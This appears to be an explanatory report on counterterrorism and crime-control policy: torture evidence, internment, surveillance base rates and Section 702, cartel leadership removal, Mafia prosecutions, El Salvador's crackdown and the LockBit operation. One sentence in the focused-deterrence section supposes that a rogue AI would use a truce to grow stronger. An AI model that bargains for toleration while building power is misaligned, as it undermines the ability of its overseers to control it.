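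False information from a prisoner can do more harm than no information. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner the CIA had handed over to Egypt, told interrogators there that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in chemical and biological weapons. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, repeated this to the United Nations in February 2003 as part of the case for war. Al-Libi withdrew the story a year later and said he had made it up to stop the mistreatment.

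### Why the dispute over torture stays open

The Senate study has weaknesses. Its staff did not interview CIA officers, because a criminal investigation was under way, though they did use interviews recorded by the agency's inspector general. The committee's Republicans took no part, and according to KEYT, six of the seven signed a dissent saying the programme had saved lives. Some senators called the study a "prosecutor's brief", a phrase of Brennan's quoted in MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). Outsiders can't settle the argument themselves because the full text, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, is still classified.

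More openness would help, but it would not provide the missing comparison between torture and lawful interviews. A proper test would randomly assign similar prisoners to one or the other, then check everything they said. Without such a test, each side collects anecdotes. The essay *Toward a Science of Torture?* points out that the test would be plainly unethical and argues that a rigorous comparison is impossible in any case.

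Governments that torture tend to hide the evidence. Everything Is Horrible's *Does Torture Work?* notes that most American records from Iraq and French records from Algiers are closed to scholars. The political scientist Ron Hassner looked for better records in the archives of the Spanish Inquisition, which was not embarrassed by torture and whose clerks wrote down what the torturers and their victims said. His *Anatomy of Torture* (2022) uses cases from Spain and Mexico between 1484 and 1610, many of them about secret Jewish communities.

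He found that torture often produced reliable information. Tortured and untortured witnesses gave matching accounts of people, places, events and practices, he reports in the abstract of a related article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020). The inquisitors still distrusted testimony given under torture, and used torture mainly to test information they already had from other sources.

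This is good evidence against the common claim that people under torture never tell the truth, but much weaker evidence that torture adds anything. If untortured witnesses named the same people, the inquisitors could have learned those names without torture, which mostly gave them confirmation. Some of the matches may also have come from the questions, since a person in agony who is asked about a particular neighbour can guess which answer will end the pain. And the inquisitors could take years over a case, while police hunting for a bomb may have hours. Hassner concludes that torture has never found a "ticking bomb" and never will, and on his research page, *Intelligence and Interrogation*, he describes what American torture yielded as "often modest and often misleading". The historian Soyer (2017) thinks the Inquisition's record mainly shows why torture is counterproductive.

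In *The (In)effectiveness of Torture for Combating Insurgency* (2014), Christopher Sullivan asked whether insurgents kill fewer people after the government tortures. He used monthly data on Guatemalan municipalities from 1977 to 1994, from press and human rights sources and thousands of interviews. He matched places where government forces had tortured people with similar places where they had not, then compared how the number of killings changed. Killings by insurgents showed no consistent change after torture, while killings by government forces rose.

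Sullivan's method counts results, so it avoids the argument over who revealed what. But it can only include torture that somebody reported, and the data might omit a secret interrogation that led police to a weapons store. Guatemalan forces also tortured people to spread terror, not only to question them. Sullivan's result is therefore better evidence about torture as governments at war usually practise it than about the careful questioning of one well-chosen prisoner.

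### What lawful interviews produce

Psychologists can't test torture, but they can test milder pressure in a laboratory, where they know who is guilty. Melissa Russano and colleagues did this in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005). Each student was paired with an actor posing as another student, and the two were supposed to solve some logic problems separately. In half of the sessions, the actor asked for help with one of these problems, and most of the students cheated by giving it. An experimenter then accused every student of cheating and asked for a signed confession.

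The experimenter sometimes played down the seriousness of the offence and offered excuses for it, a tactic called minimization. Sometimes the experimenter offered a deal in which a student who confessed would be treated more leniently.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% |
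| Both | 87% | 43% |

Pressure produced more true confessions, which is presumably why interrogators believe in it, but it increased false confessions by a larger factor. A guilty student was almost eight times as likely to confess as an innocent one when neither tactic was used, but only twice as likely when both were.

The damage is worse when most suspects are innocent. If the police question 100 people and ten are guilty, the figures in the table imply about five true and five false confessions without pressure, and about nine true and 39 false confessions with both tactics. The exact percentages won't apply to police questioning, because a student who admits to cheating risks far less than a terrorism suspect does. A confession is also easier to obtain than a useful fact about someone else.

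Other experiments have looked at facts of that kind by testing a method named after Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator who questioned captured Allied pilots during the Second World War. Scharff was friendly and rarely pressed for an answer. He talked at length about what he already knew, so that a pilot thought there was little left to hide. He then made claims instead of asking questions, and waited for the pilot to confirm or correct them. If the pilot let slip something new, Scharff showed no interest.

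The Swedish psychologist Pär Anders Granhag and his colleagues tested the Scharff technique on volunteers playing informants who knew about a planned attack. The volunteers had reasons to reveal some details and hold back others. In several experiments, the technique produced more new information than direct questions did, and the volunteers tended to underestimate how much they had revealed. A volunteer playing a half-willing informant is an easier subject than a committed militant. Still, CIA officers reached a similar view from experience. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, they repeatedly judged that confronting prisoners with information the agency already had was the most effective method.

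The best evidence on real suspects comes from Britain, where police record their interviews. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (2013), Laurence Alison and colleagues analysed 418 interviews with 29 terrorism suspects. They rated how each interviewer behaved, how the suspect responded and how much useful information the interview produced. Suspects gave more information when interviewers were respectful and left them free to choose whether to talk. Even a little sarcasm or hostility was associated with less information.

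Some of the causation may run the other way, since it is easy to be pleasant to a suspect who is already talking. The police were also working under British law, so the study compares good lawful interviews with bad ones and doesn't compare either with torture. Still, lawful interviewers have a method that works on some committed suspects, and they can keep improving it by studying recordings, which torturers rarely keep.

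### Internment in Northern Ireland

Internment means holding people on suspicion without trial, so the authorities do not have to meet a court's standard of proof. In August 1971 the government of Northern Ireland, with British approval, used it against the Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule. Soldiers arrested 342 people on the morning of 9 August.

| Period | Deaths in the conflict | Average per month |
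|---|---|---|
| January 1971 to 8 August 1971 | 34 | about 5 |
| 9 August 1971 to December 1971 | about 140 | about 30 |
| 1972 | about 480 | about 40 |

The lists were poor because police intelligence was out of date, and many of those arrested were old republicans or civil rights activists. The authorities released more than 100 within two days. Many IRA members had expected the operation and were sleeping away from home. Four days after the arrests, Joe Cahill, who commanded the IRA in Belfast, gave a press conference there and claimed that it had lost only about 30 men. He had reason to play down his losses, but the fact that he was free to hold a press conference suggests that the operation had missed its main targets.

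The government also interned only Catholics until 1973, although Protestant paramilitaries were killing people too. A young Catholic man could therefore expect trouble whether or not he joined the IRA, and Kalyvas's theory predicts that force will fail in that situation.

Other factors besides internment contributed to the rise in deaths. The IRA had been stepping up its bombing before August, and in January 1972 soldiers shot dead 13 people at a march in Derry, which brought the IRA many recruits. But the march was a protest against internment, so the shootings were partly a consequence of it. Deaths also jumped too suddenly in August for the earlier trend to easily explain the increase.

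Interrogators hooded 14 prisoners, forced them to stand against walls, played loud noise, and deprived them of sleep, food and drink. Some prisoners did provide intelligence, and in 1972 a government committee under Lord Parker credited such interrogations with identifying some 700 IRA members and explaining 85 earlier incidents. The interrogators had chosen men whom they expected to know a lot, so we can't fairly compare their answers with those of other prisoners. One of the committee's three members dissented, and the British prime minister, Edward Heath, banned the techniques. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they were inhuman and degrading but did not call them torture.

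An earlier campaign complicates the case against internment. Between 1956 and 1962 the IRA attacked targets along the border, and both Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic interned its members. The campaign died out, but the IRA had little public support, the governments had better lists of whom to arrest, and IRA members had no refuge across the border. In 1971 the Republic did not intern anyone, so wanted men could move there. Internment may work when a government detains people on the scale of El Salvador's mass arrests, or when it knows whom to arrest and can reach nearly all of them, though a government that knows its opponents that well can often prosecute them instead.

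Britain interned nearly 2,000 people before ending the policy in December 1975. Earlier that year, a committee under Lord Gardiner, who had dissented over the interrogations, had advised that long-term detention fed a widespread sense of grievance. By then the authorities relied mainly on criminal trials, though in special courts without juries.

### Searching for a few plotters among millions

Surveillance raises a problem of arithmetic, because plotters are so rare. Take a population of 100 million that includes 1,000 of them, and a test that catches 99 percent of plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else:

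- It correctly flags 990 plotters.
- It wrongly flags 0.1 percent of 99,999,000 people, which is about 100,000.

A flagged person therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being a plotter, even though the test is far better than any that exists. If an investigator needed a week to clear each flagged person, clearing them all would take about 2,000 working years. If the test wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent people, it would flag a million of them.

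One way around this is to apply a second test of the same quality to the people flagged by the first, which would leave 980 plotters and about 100 innocents. That works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both flag people who call Yemen, they will flag the same aid workers and grandmothers. The other way is to test only people there is already reason to suspect. Among 1,000 associates of a known terrorist, ten of whom are plotters, the same test would flag about ten plotters and one innocent person.

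Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) includes a November 2026 letter in which civil liberties groups warned that AI tools make it cheaper for governments to analyse people's data on a large scale. An AI system might review 100,000 flagged people in a day, which would relieve the investigators, but it would separate plotters from innocents only if it had evidence that the first test did not use.

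### What the surveillance reviews found

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed two American programmes that differ in this respect. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most phone calls in the United States. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In the other, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the NSA collects the messages of selected foreigners abroad. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified files, reviewed both.

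In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference. The records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. Officials had argued that with the programme they could have caught one of the September 11 hijackers, who had phoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego. The board replied that the government could have traced those calls from the Yemeni number without collecting everybody else's records. Three of the board's five members wanted to end the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

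The board's report on Section 702, six months later, was much more favourable. It counted about 30 cases in which the surveillance had given the first lead to an unknown terrorist or plot. In 2009, for example, the NSA was already watching the email account of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan, whom it had reason to suspect. It found Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado and was planning to bomb the New York subway, when he wrote to that account for advice on making explosives.

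In 2023 the board again found Section 702 valuable, but a majority saw little proof that the FBI's searches of the collected messages for information about Americans were valuable. The majority wanted a court to approve access to the results, and two members disagreed. In January 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

A British review, David Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), was more favourable to bulk surveillance. Anderson, a barrister, had been the government's independent reviewer of terrorism laws. He and a small team with security clearance studied about 60 cases and the agencies' internal documents, and asked each time whether another method could have done the same job. They concluded that bulk interception, bulk phone and internet records, and bulk databases of personal information had all proved useful.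 The alternatives would often have been slower, riskier or more intrusive, or would not have worked at all. Anderson also saw a case for bulk hacking, but considered it unproven.

Anderson asked the right question, and had enough access to answer it better than most outsiders. But the intelligence agencies supplied the cases, and nobody can rerun an investigation to see how it would have gone without the bulk data. His findings on phone records seem to contradict the American board's, though the two countries used the records differently. The NSA could search its collection only for links to terrorism, while the British agencies also used theirs against spies and other threats. The British agencies mostly started from a suspect and used the data to find his contacts, which avoids much of the base-rate problem. Neither review supports the idea that a computer can pick unknown terrorists out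 of a whole population.

### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues because court orders already in force remain valid until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court reportedly approved the current orders in March, so they last until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The government had 349,823 targets in 2025, so it would probably have to drop most of them.

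Congress has argued less about the collection of data than about searches of it for information about Americans. Reformers want the FBI to get a warrant before those searches. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported that Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, told Congress it would be a mistake to require a separate warrant for information the government already holds. The groups in the November letter replied with a list of abuses, including searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

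The FBI appears able to work with fewer searches. By its own count, it made 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94 percent, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law. No official account shows that the drop let a plot succeed, but the public might not hear of such a plot. The court's latest opinion on the programme is also hard to assess because it was still secret almost two weeks after the legal deadline for declassifying it, as Baratta (2026) reported in September in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

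The House passed a renewal in April without a warrant requirement, and in June the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. As of 18 November, supporters were still trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that month that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). His testimony doesn't show whether the agencies could manage without Section 702, because the old court orders have kept it running. If those orders expire in March and nothing replaces them, the agencies will have to work without it.

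## Crackdowns on cartels and mafias

When police arrest a drug trafficker, his customers remain, and someone else may start selling to them. An illegal business can outlast everyone who once ran it, so organized crime researchers study where the business went after a crackdown as well as whom the police caught.

### Where crime goes

The drug trade offers examples of four kinds of displacement:

- *Place*: After the United States restricted sales of the cold medicine pseudoephedrine in 2006, much of the production of methamphetamine moved to Mexico.
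- *Method*: Mexico then restricted pseudoephedrine too, and producers switched to a recipe that doesn't need it.
- *Product*: China banned all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, and many Chinese suppliers began selling the ingredients to Mexican cartels instead.
- *Group*: Colombia broke up the Medellín and Cali cartels in the 1990s, and Mexican traffickers and smaller Colombian groups took over much of their trade.

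Sometimes crime also falls in nearby areas that the police did not target, perhaps because burglars don't know where the patrols stop. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits.

Much of the evidence comes from hot-spot policing, in which officers concentrate on the few corners or blocks with the most crime. Anthony Braga and three colleagues reviewed 65 studies of it, 27 of them randomized trials. According to the Campbell Collaboration's summary, *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024), crime fell by a small but meaningful amount at the targeted places, and the benefit was more likely to spread to neighbouring areas than the crime was to move there.

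There was less displacement than many people had expected because a lot of street crime depends on the location. If police are standing outside a bar at closing time, a man who would have started a fight there is unlikely to look for another bar. But the studies mostly checked the streets next to the hot spots, so they could have missed a dealer who moved across the city or began taking orders by phone. In an experiment on 1,919 streets in Bogotá, Christopher Blattman and colleagues found that property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, while murder and rape may have fallen.

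### Mexico's mayors and the smuggling routes

Drug smugglers have more reason to move than a man outside a bar, because a buyer will pay them at the end of the route. The best test is Mexico, where President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative PAN, began a military offensive against the cartels in December 2006.

To avoid a selection effect, Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, compared towns where the PAN narrowly won the mayor's office between 2007 and 2010 with towns where it narrowly lost. PAN mayors were more likely to help with the crackdown, but which party won a close race was largely a matter of luck, much like whether a hamlet's score in Vietnam was rounded up or down. The two groups of towns had been similar before the elections.

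Drug-related killings doubled where the PAN narrowly lost and rose to 5.5 times their earlier level where it narrowly won. The difference was 27 to 33 extra killings a year per 100,000 residents, and it lasted through the mayor's term. More than 85 percent of drug-related killings were traffickers killing each other, and the increase was concentrated in the towns that were probably most valuable to them. Dell concluded that crackdowns had weakened the group controlling a town and that rivals had then tried to replace it.

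Those rivals ran little risk of punishment, because just under 20 percent of Mexican homicides led to an arrest. A crackdown might therefore do less harm in a country whose police solve most murders. Dell recommended that Mexico focus on deterring violence and enforcing its homicide laws, and put less effort into stopping drugs.

She also used the elections to predict where the drugs would go. In her model, traffickers take the easiest road from a producing area to the US border, and a narrow PAN victory makes a town harder to pass through. Suppose the usual road takes ten hours and the next best takes 12. If a new mayor's police add the equivalent of five hours to the usual road, the traffickers will switch to the other one, which may run through a town that held no election. When a predicted route reached a town, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 percent, and the monthly chance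 of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent.

This shows that some of the traffic moved, but Dell could not estimate how much moved and how much stopped. She doubted that the drug war had produced a large, lasting fall in drug use.

Growers of coca, the plant used to make cocaine, have moved between countries in a similar way. Bolivia and Peru destroyed much of their crop in the 1990s, and cultivation shifted to Colombia. When Colombia destroyed large areas of coca in the 2000s, cultivation grew again in Peru and Bolivia, and the total stayed about the same. This was not a controlled comparison, so changes in demand may have played a part. By 2023 Colombia alone had 253,000 hectares of coca, the most the United Nations had ever recorded there.

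### Killing and capturing cartel leaders

A cartel that loses its leader still has a profitable business for others to fight over. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) studied places where President Calderón's government had killed or arrested a cartel leader or lieutenant, and used trends in similar places to estimate what would have happened otherwise. It found that killings among traffickers rose, mostly in the first six months after a leader's removal. It also found that killings of other people rose, and that this increase lasted longer.

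Good Authority, a political science website, lists four explanations for why killings rise after a cartel loses its leader: would-be successors fight each other, rival cartels attack while the group is weak, lower-ranking members begin to prey on local people, and the cartel may retaliate against the government. The explanation about lower-ranking members best fits the lasting rise in killings outside the drug trade, because gunmen who have lost their boss and their wages may turn to robbery and extortion.

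Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, independently reached a similar result from the timing of captures. They found that capturing a leader raised the homicide rate in the municipality by about 80 percent for at least a year, with smaller increases elsewhere in the cartel's territory. The journalists' network OCCRP, in *The Kingpin Fallacy*, reported their estimate that such captures had led to 11,626 additional homicides. But according to a Cato Institute research brief, Lindo and Padilla-Romo also found that the first major operations of the drug war did not in themselves raise homicides. Losing a leader therefore seems to have caused more violence than the arrival of soldiers.

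Research summarized in the Mexico Violence Resource Project's *Kingpin Strategy* links killing a cartel leader to more violence than arresting him, and suggests that removing mid-level members may reduce violence for a short time. The first finding would favour a defender who has to make arrests. But the leaders who die in shoot-outs may be the ones with the most gunmen, and their cartels might have been more violent afterwards even if the leaders had been arrested.

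### Sinaloa and Jalisco since 2024

Ismael Zambada helped found the Sinaloa cartel and ran it for decades without going to prison. On 25 July 2024 he went to a meeting near Culiacán. Joaquín Guzmán López, a son of his former partner "El Chapo", had him hooded and tied up and took him to Texas, where American agents arrested him, according to Infobae's *Ganaderos, sindicalistas y síndicos* (2026). On 9 September war broke out between Zambada's faction (the Mayos) and El Chapo's sons (the Chapitos).

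Homicides in the state of Sinaloa rose from 82 in August to 187 in October, according to official figures in Expansión Política's *“Los Chapitos” vs. “Los Mayitos”* (2026). The state prosecutor counted 3,181 deaths over two years, while a broader tally cited by Infobae reached 3,821, with another 4,406 people missing. David Mora of the International Crisis Group told El Español, in *Sinaloa, dos años bajo el fuego* (2026), that the state's worst peaks of violence over two decades came when factions of the cartel fought each other.

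This case is a poor test of what happens when police arrest a leader, because the Mayos also had a betrayal to avenge. They might have gone to war even if Guzmán López had killed Zambada himself, with no government involved.

President Claudia Sheinbaum took office in October 2024 and came under pressure from Donald Trump, who threatened military action inside Mexico. Her government pursued both factions of the Sinaloa Cartel. By September 2026 more than 40 of their operatives were dead or in custody, though the top leaders remained free, according to El Punto Crítico's *Cumple dos años guerra en Cártel de Sinaloa* (2026). Mexico also handed 92 wanted people to the United States without ordinary extradition, according to WOLA, a human rights organization in Washington.

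On 22 February 2026 Mexican forces killed Nemesio Oseguera, "El Mencho", the leader of the Jalisco New Generation Cartel. Small Wars Journal reported that the raid and the cartel's response left 73 people dead, including 25 members of the National Guard, and that marines captured Oseguera's successor in April. By September the cartel had not visibly split, possibly because no rival was strong enough to challenge it at home.

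Mexico's military captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, known as "El Chapo Isidro", an important ally of the Mayos, on 20 November. Four soldiers and seven attackers died, according to The Korea Times' *Mexico captures top drug lord 'El Chapo Isidro'* (2026). In *Chapo Isidro's Capture Shakes Up the Sinaloa Cartel War*, Dittmar (2026) thought his arrest could shift the balance between the factions but saw no sign that their war was ending.

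Yet homicides across Mexico fell by half over the same period, from 86.9 a day in September 2024 to 43.4 in October 2026, according to official figures in Infobae's *Gobierno de México reporta baja del 50% en homicidio doloso* (2026). This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing leaders always makes a country more violent. Sheinbaum's government has also arrested many financiers and regional commanders, which may matter more than removing leaders. But homicide figures omit people who disappear. In Sinaloa, a group of families searching for missing relatives has counted more than 6,000 disappearances since the war began, while the authorities acknowledge 2,300, according to El Universal's *Culiacán busca recuperar la paz y la noche*.

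### Why a network can recover stronger

In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot studied how criminals replace lost colleagues. They used Dutch police intelligence on cannabis growers to map who worked with whom and what job each person did. They then ran computer simulations in which police arrested either the best-connected people or people with particular skills. In the simulations, the remaining members looked for replacements, often through people they already knew.

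The arrests did little lasting damage, and the network often became more efficient, with fewer steps between its members. Suppose a grower sells only through a broker and has never met the retailer. After police arrest the broker, a cousin introduces the grower to the retailer, and they start to deal directly. The goods now pass through fewer hands, but the grower can identify the retailer if he is arrested himself.

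Duijn and his colleagues therefore recommended disrupting a network early, before it has learned to recover, and continuing to disrupt it, since each recovery exposes more of its members. Their result depends on the assumption that members can find replacements, and a simulation can't show how many people would rather quit. The result also suggests that arrests achieve more when the people arrested are willing to talk.

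### How prosecutors weakened the Mafia

The Mafia's rule of silence protected its bosses, who rarely committed crimes themselves. For decades, prosecutors in the United States and Italy convicted mostly low-ranking men whom a boss could easily replace.

In 1968 the US Congress allowed federal investigators to tap phones with a judge's warrant. Two years later it passed the RICO Act, which made it a crime to run an organization through a "pattern" of crimes, meaning at least two within ten years. A boss who only gave orders could now go to prison for decades. Congress also authorized witness protection, which gave people who testified a new name and a home far away. In terms of the information model, the long sentences gave members more to gain from informing, and witness protection made it less dangerous. In 1986 a jury convicted the leaders of three of New York's five Mafia families.

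Such bargains can be hard to accept. Salvatore Gravano, whose testimony helped convict the mafia boss John Gotti in 1992, served about five years despite admitting to a part in 19 murders.

In 1982 Italy made membership of a mafia-type association a crime and let courts confiscate property if a suspect could not explain its lawful origin. In 1984 Tommaso Buscetta, whose relatives had died in a war between Sicilian clans, described the structure of the Sicilian Mafia to the judge Giovanni Falcone. A trial in Palermo ended in 1987 with more than 300 convictions, and Italy's highest court upheld most of them in January 1992. The Mafia murdered Falcone that May and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in July.

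The murders turned the public further against the Mafia. The government sent soldiers to Sicily and cut imprisoned bosses off from the outside, and police caught the Mafia's leader, Salvatore Riina, in January 1993. By 1996 more than 1,000 former members of Italian crime groups were cooperating with the state. Homicides in Italy fell from about 1,900 in 1991 to somewhat over 300 a year recently. Murder fell in many other rich countries too, so the anti-mafia laws can't explain the whole decline.

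An earlier Italian campaign operated under far fewer restraints. In the 1920s Benito Mussolini's prefect in Palermo, Cesare Mori, arrested thousands of people, besieged towns and took suspects' families hostage. Murders in the province fell from 200 in 1925 to 23 in 1928, but the Mafia re-emerged after the dictatorship collapsed in 1943. Mori had forced many members to hide or emigrate and had done little about their protectors among the rich. The later trials did more lasting damage to the Mafia, although they took longer to suppress violence.

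The lawful approach also led to mistakes. In 1985 a court sentenced the television presenter Enzo Tortora to ten years in prison, largely on the word of cooperating gangsters who had lied, and an appeal court cleared him a year later. Some of the business also passed to other groups, and the 'Ndrangheta, a mafia from Calabria, became Italy's leading cocaine importer. It has produced fewer informers because its clans are built on families, and a man who testifies may have to send his own brothers to prison. Prosecutors have still made progress, convicting 207 people in a mass trial that ended in 2023.

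### Saving the heaviest punishment for violence

Police can also try to make criminals less violent without ending their business. In *focused deterrence*, they meet members of violent gangs and warn that if anyone in a gang kills somebody, every agency will focus on the whole gang. They also offer help to members who want to leave. Boston introduced the approach in 1996, and murders of young people fell by about 63 percent.

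A small police force can deter several gangs from killing even if it has only enough officers to crack down on one. Suppose there are ten gangs. If the police pick a gang at random, each runs a 10 percent risk whether or not it kills anyone. If they instead promise to target the next gang that kills, the first gang to kill is almost certain to face a crackdown, and any gang that stays peaceful is safe.

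The police put pressure on the gang's other members for offences they have themselves committed, such as selling drugs or breaking probation, so the threat can be lawful even though it falls on the group. Braga and colleagues reviewed 24 evaluations and found that the approach was associated with a moderate reduction in crime. None of the evaluations was a randomized trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects. Cities often start such programmes after a particularly violent year, so violence might have fallen anyway.

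Benjamin Lessing extended this logic to cartels in *Making Peace in Drug Wars* (2017). A cartel may attack the state to frighten officials, lower the bribes they demand or change a policy such as extradition. Lessing argued that the decision depends on how much worse the state will treat a cartel that fights than one that hides. Suppose that attacking officials would gain a cartel $10 million. Under constant repression, it loses $50 million whether it fights or hides, so it might as well fight. Under conditional repression, it loses $50 million if it fights and $20 million if it hides, so it hides because fighting would lose it an extra $30 million to gain $10 million.

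President Calderón's policy was constant repression, and Lessing attributed much of the cartels' fighting with the state to it. Rio de Janeiro tried the opposite, conditional repression, from 2008. Its police announced which slum they would occupy next so that gangs could leave without a battle, and they focused more on guns than on drugs. Gunfights fell sharply at first, but the programme later broke down amid police abuses and a budget crisis. Lessing noted that conditional repression is hard to sustain politically because it looks like tolerance of drug dealing. He studied only a few countries, so his cases illustrate his argument better than they test it.

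A defender can agree to leave an adversary alone in exchange for peace only if the adversary does tolerable harm while it stays quiet. Such a bargain would be dangerous with a rogue AI, which might use the time to grow stronger.

### El Salvador

El Salvador is the strongest case for suspending rights. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled many of its poor neighbourhoods, extorted shops and bus drivers, and killed people who crossed between their territories.

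| Year | Official homicides per 100,000 people | Government policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 70 | Ordinary policing |
| 2013 | about 40 | Truce between the gangs |
| 2015 | about 105 | Crackdown after the truce collapsed |
| 2021 | 18 | Nayib Bukele's first term as president |
| 2022 | 8 | State of emergency from March |
| 2024 | 1.9 | State of emergency |

In March 2012, El Salvador's government moved gang leaders to more comfortable prisons as part of a gang truce, and homicides fell by about half within weeks. The truce broke down over the next two years. It had shown that the leaders could start and stop much of the killing, so a low homicide rate did not prove that the gangs were weak.

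Journalists and the US Treasury have reported that Bukele's government also made a secret deal with the gangs after he took office in 2019. Bukele denies this. Over one weekend in March 2022 the gangs killed 87 people, apparently because the deal had collapsed. The legislature declared a state of emergency, which suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest and let the police hold people for 15 days before bringing them to a judge. It renewed the measure month after month, and police arrested more than 90,000 people in a country of about six million.

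The official homicide figures leave out people killed by the police and may miss bodies in hidden graves. But even if the true number for 2024 was five times the official one, the rate would have been about half that of 2021. Many residents can now visit relatives across a former gang boundary and keep a shop open without paying extortion. These large benefits explain much of Bukele's popularity.

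But about 85 percent of the fall since 2015 came before the emergency. The government has released about 8,000 detainees, which implies that at least 9 percent of the arrests were unjustified. Human rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody. Courts have tried defendants in groups of hundreds, so nobody knows how many of the remaining prisoners belonged to a gang.

The crackdown worked where internment in Northern Ireland had failed, partly because these gangs were easier to find and beat. Many members had tattoos and lived openly in the neighbourhoods they controlled. The gangs had no foreign sponsor and little money or heavy weaponry. The police also arrested so many people that few were left to replace those in prison.

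An earlier Salvadoran crackdown offers some support for the view that courts had hindered the fight against gangs. From July 2003 police arrested nearly 20,000 suspected gang members in a year, but judges released most of them for lack of evidence, and homicides rose. Bukele faced no such obstacle, because his party had dismissed the top constitutional judges in May 2021. It also dismissed the attorney general, whose office was investigating the talks with the gangs. Salvadorans became safer from the gangs, but they lost much of their protection from the government. The new judges allowed Bukele to run for re-election in 2024 despite a constitutional ban, and the legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2025. That year police also arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who had investigated government corruption.

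Ecuador's president, Daniel Noboa, tried something similar in January 2024, when he declared an "internal armed conflict" and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Homicides fell that year but reached a record in 2025. Ecuador's gangs earned money from cocaine shipments to Europe and the United States and had better weapons than the Salvadoran gangs. As the authorities removed their leaders, the gangs split and fought over the ports.

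## Police action against ransomware, botnets and online markets

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency, for the key. Most gangs also steal a copy of the data and threaten to publish it. Like a cartel, a ransomware gang can replace lost members, but it keeps its tools and records on servers, which police can sometimes enter from another country. Online crime also leaves enough data for researchers to measure the effect of a police operation from week to week.

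### How the business works

Few ransomware gangs carry out the whole crime themselves. Developers write the ransomware and run a "leak site" where they name victims and publish stolen data. Affiliates rent these tools and carry out the attacks. Affiliates of LockBit, for several years the most active group, kept 80 percent of each ransom, according to PCrisk's *LockBit Ransomware Admin Unmasked*. Access brokers sell affiliates a way into a company's network, such as an employee's password, and money launderers convert ransoms paid in cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

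Brokers often get their passwords from a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely through command servers, usually without the owners noticing. Some of these computers run an infostealer, which copies saved passwords, or a loader, which installs other criminals' software for a fee. One attack can use several of these services. Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) describes a case in which the infostealer StealC installed a loader, which installed LockBit's ransomware.

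Police can reach most parts of this business, but each has its own difficulty:

| Part of the business | What police can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Arrest them, or name and sanction them | Many live in Russia |
| Affiliates | Identify them from the developers' records | They can join another gang |
| Servers and web domains | Seize or copy them | Criminals can rent new ones within days |
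| Infected computers | Disconnect or clean them | They belong to private owners |
| Ransom money | Freeze it at a cryptocurrency exchange | Launderers move it quickly |

### Operation Cronos

The National Crime Agency, which handles serious and organized crime in Britain, led the operation against the ransomware group LockBit with the FBI and police from nine other countries. LockBit had 194 affiliates, who built more than 7,000 attacks with its tools between June 2022 and February 2024, according to the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. American officials put the group's income from ransoms at over $500 million, The Stack reported.

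1. *Infiltration*: Investigators secretly entered LockBit's network and collected records of its affiliates and victims.
2. *Seizure*: On 20 February 2024 the NCA revealed that it had taken over the leak site and the system that affiliates used to build attacks. Its partners took down 28 of the affiliates' servers, arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine, and froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, according to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*.
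3. *Help for victims*: The police found over 1,000 decryption keys, and had more than 2,500 by May. They also put free decryption tools online, as Help Net Security's *LockBit takedown* (2024) reported.
4. *Exposure*: The NCA spent a week publishing LockBit's secrets on LockBit's own leak site. On 7 May Britain, the United States and Australia identified the group's leader, "LockBitSupp", as a Russian named Dmitry Khoroshev and imposed sanctions on him. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his identity.

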